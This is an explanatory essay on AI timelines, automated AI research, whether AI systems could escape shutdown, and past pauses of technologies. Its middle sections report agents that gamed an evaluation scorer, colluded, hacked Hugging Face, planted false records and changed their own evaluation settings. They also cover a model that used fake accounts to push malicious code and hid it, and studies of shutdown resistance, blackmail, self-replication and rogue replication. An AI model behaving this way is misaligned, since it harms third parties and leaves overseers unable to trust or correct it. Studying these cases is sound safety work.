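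Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for two years, the length of one Congress, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold, from a week to roughly two years.

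Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend line treats every doubling of task length as about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so the chart exaggerates some of the earlier progress. But the assumption held up fairly well outside that range, so the study gives little reason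 to dismiss models' gains beyond 30 minutes.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that 2030 is a plausible deadline comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there, until 29 October, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

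The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to take much of the case on trust, although METR's investigators saw that evidence and accepted no payment from Anthropic. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

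METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A small randomised pilot also found a speed-up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain for four months, but the pilot tested only one task, which had a clear target.

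### How faster researchers shorten the wait for the next model

Doubling researchers' speed less than doubles the speed of research, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Suppose a company would need six months to develop its next model without AI's help, and AI makes its researchers *L* times as fast.

People's work may account for three of the six months, and unavoidable waiting for experiments and training for the other three. Development then takes 3/*L* + 3 months, so extra labour cannot bring it below three. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

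Researchers may instead need fewer experiments if they think harder about each one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and compute for experiments are about equally important, so algorithms improve √*L* times as fast. If only half of normal progress comes from better algorithms, and the rest comes from bigger training runs that AI does not speed up, overall progress is (1 + √*L*)/2 times as fast as normal and the next model takes 12/(1 + √*L*) months.

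| How much faster researchers work | Months to next model if waiting is unavoidable | Months if thought can replace some experiments |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 times | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 times | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 times | 3.0 | 1.1 |

By similar reasoning, Cotra estimates that researchers must work four to nine times as fast for overall progress to double. The figure may now be nearer ten, because the easiest discoveries are made first and the company needs ever more labour to keep up the pace. Anthropic staff informally report that they are working about twelve times as fast.

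Up to a speedup of about nine times, the two assumptions give similar results, so they are hard to distinguish with today's data. Beyond that, the difference becomes very large. Suppose researchers start out four times as fast and each new model doubles their speed. Eight generations, which would normally take 48 months, would take about 25 if the waiting is unavoidable and about 15 if thought can replace experiments. In the second case, the company would develop the eighth model in roughly two weeks, which is hard to believe because a large training run can take more than a month. Much of the disagreement about 2030 is therefore about whether better AI researchers can learn enough from fewer and smaller experiments.

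### Forecasts and how they have done

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might surpass people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. In their scenario, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then speed up AI research in 2027, leading to superintelligence by early 2028 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*).

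Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had so far run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, and raised this to about 75% in July. Their group's dates for the main milestones have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation forward by more than a year. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" for 2027, roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

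| When forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the AI 2027 scenario | Early 2028 |
| Around January 2026 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

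The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its main evidence was METR's Anthropic investigation, which the forecasters took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

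Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, forecasters have recently been too cautious about automated research. But a forecast that changes this much because of one heavily redacted report could be reversed just as quickly.

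Nikola Jurkovic's estimate of about even odds of surviving to the end of 2030 is a personal judgement about both how soon AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so someone could agree with his timeline without accepting his odds.

A broader survey gave much later dates, but it is old. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, so researchers outside the forecasting groups also change their minds quickly.

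### Reasons to expect slower progress

AI depends on chip factories and power lines, which take years to build however fast software improves. Anthropic itself lists chip production and electricity grid growth among the possible limits on AI progress. But these limits may not hold AI back before 2030. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by then, with power and chips as the tightest constraints.

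Data could be a harder limit. Another Epoch study from 2024 projected that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning reduces their need for text, but it works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

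*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this case with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's chart implies that the best models in September should have had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. Naam estimates that the figure for real work at OpenAI was about 12 minutes, and that it was growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a problem, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and it fits OpenAI's finding that agents fail more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Anthropic might be far ahead, but it has not published comparable data.

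The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a broader reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they must first learn where it fails. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

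This is a good argument against expecting AI to run most of the economy by 2030. It is weaker against automated AI research, because AI companies adopt their own tools quickly and slow adoption in places like hospitals will not delay their training runs. The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. But if slow adoption meant that most businesses could still manage without AI in 2030, a government would find it easier to switch systems off, and the soft point of no return would come later than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest.

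### When AI becomes capable and when it becomes unstoppable

Even if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 as forecast, AI would not necessarily be unstoppable that year. The systems would still run on chips in data centres, and a government could cut off the power unless the systems were already beyond shutdown. Their arrival also would not by itself make a halt to AI development unenforceable, although that risk grows as training needs less compute.

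Theft could make AI harder to stop much sooner. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. The United States could then no longer stop that technology alone, although the two governments could still stop it together.

The soft point of no return could also come before AI is superhuman. So even if the sceptics are right that powerful AI will take longer to arrive, a halt may stop being possible before it does.

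If AI automates its own research in late 2027, it is already too late for a law that takes two years to put controls in place first, and governments would have to rely on powers they hold now. If it happens in 2030, Congress could begin work on such a law in 2027 and finish in time. An international agreement might need longer. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build their inspection systems and the trust behind them.

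## Could AI systems become impossible to switch off?

Every publicly known AI system can still be switched off. But in July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations and people during tests, although nobody had told them to. Some of the skills they showed would also help a system avoid being switched off.

To get beyond shutdown, a system would need:

1. a reason to stay on;
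2. access to computers that its developer doesn't control;
3. money or human allies to keep those computers running;
4. the ability to survive when companies and governments work together to stop it.

These conditions are separate. A model that strongly resists shutdown can do little to prevent it if it can run only on its developer's servers. A criminal could keep a stolen model running even if the model had no tendency to resist shutdown.

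### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on Sol.

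The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out what the hidden data was, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it improperly. On 11 July hundreds of them began breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI had not set up any such check of the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

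Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned. "We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process stopped them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the internal model.

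OpenAI had already paused some evaluations after agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. It wiped the messages that agents had left and restarted on a fresh system, but new agents were exchanging messages again within about a day. The trouble also continued after 13 July. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI could stop agents once it knew about them, but it didn't always know what they were doing, and the behaviour returned when it launched new ones.

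METR's investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained false records that agents had planted. But all the cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

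In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, as they might have done if they wanted to survive a shutdown. They ran programs on other organisations' computers, but the models stayed on OpenAI's computers, where someone could have shut them down.

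### Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

Two weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to find out the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

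In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

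AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. No agent had tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the task they had been given. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which may have made them more likely to try forbidden ones. In other runs, they had the instructions they needed and still misbehaved. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real.

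*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported that, when the scenario was replayed in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, according to AISI (2026).

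Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models detecting that they were being tested. If the models detected the tests, the improvement may disappear outside them.

There is little public evidence about how AI agents behave in ordinary use. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three break-ins the company had already disclosed. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. But the types of transcript it lists come mainly from testing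 and training, so the search provides little evidence about agents' behaviour with customers.

### Would an AI system have a reason to stay on?

An AI system could resist shutdown without being conscious or afraid of death. Ball argues that it may be rational for any capable agent with a long-term objective to protect its computing power, money and copies of itself, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve.

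In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several leading models of the time sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown. In some versions of the test, this happened in up to 97% of trials.

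Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were confusing because they told the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When the researchers stated clearly that accepting shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the job. The result is only partly reassuring, because people will often give agents long tasks without saying what to do about a shutdown.

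In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 as a fictional company's email agent. The model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in 96% of runs it threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had designed the story to leave it few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a variant where the model first had to judge whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs it judged real and 7% of those it judged to be tests. Artificial tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

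The Hugging Face agents often put themselves at risk. Some volunteered for experiments likely to crash them or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". But the group's work continued after it lost members. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others. A group like this might work to keep a project going even if no single agent cared about its own survival, and stopping one agent would achieve little.

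### Could it run on someone else's computers?

A model can survive the loss of its developer's servers only if a copy of its weights exists somewhere else. Copying and running a model takes less equipment than people may expect. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. One server with eight high-end chips could run it, whereas training such a model takes thousands of chips.

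Developers can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, as Anthropic has done since 2025. At a limit of ten megabits per second, copying the same model would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit is less useful against agents that can take control of the computers that enforce it, and OpenAI's agents twice gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems.

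Models can already do parts of self-replication when people ask them to. In late 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University instructed two open-weight models to copy themselves. One produced a working copy in 50% of trials and the other in 90%, but the models already had access to their weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), an AISI study, divided self-replication into smaller tasks and tested models on each. The best model at the time could rent computers from cloud companies and copy poorly protected weights, but it struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Models have become much better at hacking and long tasks since then, so these results probably understate what the best ones can do now.

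### Agents that pay their own way

A model running on rented computers would also need money to pay for them. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, the eight-chip server would cost about $210,000 a year. Ball thinks such costs are the only intrinsic limit on how far AI agents can multiply, since ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and run.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that could cover these costs without human involvement. They describe three loops that would sustain such a system: it earns and budgets money, copies itself to new computers, and changes its behaviour as conditions change. In their example, an agent designs posters online, earns more than it costs to run, and uses the surplus to start another agent. They consider this technically plausible with today's infrastructure.

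Ball goes further and calls the arrival of such agents inevitable. Some would do freelance work, although competition between agents might push their pay down to barely above their running costs. Crime can pay better, so he expects many to steal or to blackmail people with secrets found in hacked data. He is very unsure how many agents could make a living, and there may be few if it isn't very profitable.

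The evidence that any AI system has already become impossible to switch off is weak. In *From wallet to company*, the technology company EigenCloud says it has built a cartoonist agent that earns enough money to cover its own costs. EigenCloud has an interest in promoting the idea, and it built both the agent and the environment in which the agent runs. EigenCloud also imagines an agent that runs a newsletter and buys access to a model from a developer. The developer could easily stop such an agent by closing its account. Only an agent that holds a copy of the model's weights would escape that control.

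Human allies could make most of the difficult steps unnecessary. Ball has met people, some of them quite wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents on purpose. These people could use an open-weight model, so no model would have to escape. They could also pay for the first computers and pass the identity checks.

Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because it would shut the law-abiding ones out of honest work and push them towards crime, much as drug prohibition strengthened criminal markets. He would give every agent a permanent identifier, so that companies could refuse to serve the criminal ones and freeze their assets. This assumes that agents respond to incentives much as people do. A ban could also punish people who launch or knowingly host agents, which could reduce the number of agents even if some survived. One reader objected to people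 at AI companies calling the outcome inevitable while they keep building the technology. If Ball is right that alignment can't be imposed on every developer, someone will probably release such agents eventually, but we still don't know how capable or numerous they will be.

### Could it survive a coordinated response?

The largest AI systems depend heavily on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. A frontier model that locked its developer out of a data centre would still need technicians to keep the hardware working, and the authorities could cut off the electricity.

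Smaller copies are harder to find. Ball expects swarms to be extremely difficult to dismantle because they would spread across dozens of cloud companies. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying to large numbers, and thought authorities would struggle to shut down agents that used many hidden sites.

Ordinary malicious software can last for years without central support. Conficker, a program that began spreading between Windows computers in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later, despite an international campaign against it. But Conficker could hide on an office computer because it needed almost no computing power, whereas a frontier model needs expensive chips whose owner may notice a large bill or a busy server.

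METR also examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a May 2026 report. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, agents could secretly start limited operations of their own, but these would not withstand a thorough investigation. In the July incidents that followed, defenders stopped the agents after noticing them. The evidence does not suggest that the agents resisted being shut down in either case, so neither case tests how well a system that had planned for a shutdown would do.

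Stopping a widespread system could also do a lot of damage. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, studied three drastic responses: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised software to hunt the rogue AI. None looked dependable, and the first two would be disasters themselves. Smaller disruptions can also cause harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone appointments. A government that shut down a large cloud company to remove a few hidden agents might cause similar disruption. The OpenAI and AISI agents could be stopped without much harm because nobody depended on them.

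### What could change by 2030

Today's models have shown that they can hack, deceive people and work in large groups without permission, but not that they can move themselves to outside computers, pay for those computers and stay there while people search for them. These steps depend on skills that are improving quickly, so it would be unwise to assume that models will still be unable to take them in 2030.

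Hardware will probably become less of an obstacle too. If developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models, an agent as capable as one that needs eight expensive chips today could later run on a single chip, which would cost its owner less and be easier to hide. But the best models at that time would probably still run in large data centres, which governments could close even if older and weaker agents survived elsewhere. Escaped agents would therefore not make it impossible to halt the development of new models, unless they became powerful enough to interfere with the people enforcing the halt.

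It is harder to predict whether people will notice a problem in time. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that defenders detected the Hugging Face attack and repaired the damage, but predicts that later failures will have far greater consequences. METR's investigators could understand that attack only by having AI agents read the records, and those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. If a company has millions of agents working in 2030, it will probably need other agents to watch them. Its staff might still be able to switch everything off, but they would depend on AI to know when they should.

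## Has anyone paused AI, or halted another valuable technology?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work for weeks at a time in 2026 because of safety concerns. But no leading developer has stopped trying to build more capable AI, even briefly. Scientists and governments have held back several other technologies, some for decades.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Gizmodo credits the letter with helping to start a public conversation about the risks of AI. But no government or laboratory adopted the pause, and Musk launched his own AI company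 a few months later.

No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the next six months, although several were working on one. Google announced Gemini Ultra that December. Someone who watched only product launches might have thought the industry had agreed to the pause. Outsiders can't tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between releases unless they can check what a company's computers are doing.

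### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training over safety in late July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped all jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

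On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have "Critical" hacking ability. This roughly means that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its safety policy to pausing development at that threshold.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded the automated monitoring of its models. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. The company also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when given the hardest tasks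 from the July evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra six days after the restart.

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and promised to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the incident suggests the August improvements were insufficient.

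Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. OpenAI had blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

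The first interruption was a slowdown, because OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and other research. But the two episodes show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice and stay in business. They also show why it matters who decides when to restart. OpenAI decided this alone both times, and the first time, an agent escaped again within a month. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

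### Anthropic's freeze and delay

Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the summer's incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, for about a month in April. Employees were making new environments faster than the company could check them, and models were learning to cheat in the faulty ones. During the freeze, reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the July incidents, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

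On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it down. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not prompted by an incident. Amodei said the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from advancing its models' capabilities.

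Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on laboratories to satisfy investors as well as keep their models safe. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would be disastrous.

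### Are these steps too small, or harmful?

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic develops six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI, waiting 14 days for each generation would gain only 84 days. Häggström considers even this figure generous, because it assumes that nothing else advances during the waits and that there are six generations to go.

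The AI Futures Project's estimates are lower still. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and when pretraining begins, the company can use what its researchers have learned since November.

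These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. They measure only time, so they exclude the benefit of the security flaws Anthropic fixed, which could be large if someone would otherwise have stolen its next model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

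Others doubt that one company stopping would help, and some think it would do harm by letting less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it loosened its commitment to pause. "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training," Jared Kaplan said at the time, as quoted by Firstpost. Amodei adds that Anthropic can get rivals to copy its safety practices by competing for staff and customers, and that this works best when Anthropic is ahead. OpenAI argued in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

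Häggström rejects this on moral grounds. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He favours a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote an essay against SURA, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to him.

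Häggström's principle is compelling only if a company's decision to stop would delay the disaster. If a rival is a month behind and equally reckless, stopping delays it by about a month. The announcement might also influence governments, which is the main reason for a company to stop alone, but that effect is very hard to estimate. Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, but would resume slowly if negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race.

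The case against pausing alone is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and there is no sign that the company lost its place among the leading developers as a result. Developers could probably take more pauses of this length than they have so far without falling behind.

### Genetic engineering in 1974

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The scientists feared that a modified gut bacterium might escape and spread, though nobody had fallen ill.

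The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Researchers could do most of the postponed experiments in sealed laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside. Having a safer way to do the research they wanted probably made the moratorium much easier to accept.

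No inspectors checked compliance. Berg later wrote that scientists had observed the moratorium universally, which is plausible because few laboratories could do the work and most of their scientists knew one another. The known violations came later, when the work could make money. Stephen Hall's history *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used genetic material that federal officials had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright argues that commercial interest and competition between countries helped weaken the American and British rules in the following years.

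### Human cloning and gene editing

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult's cell, dozens of countries banned human cloning. Nearly thirty years later, no birth of a human clone has been confirmed. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never proved it. Human cloning was easy to give up because few people wanted a clone, infertile couples could use IVF, and the method was very unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs.

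Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, and none explicitly allowed it. Despite such prohibitions, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born when his work became public in November 2018. A third child followed. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but did not publicly raise the alarm. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

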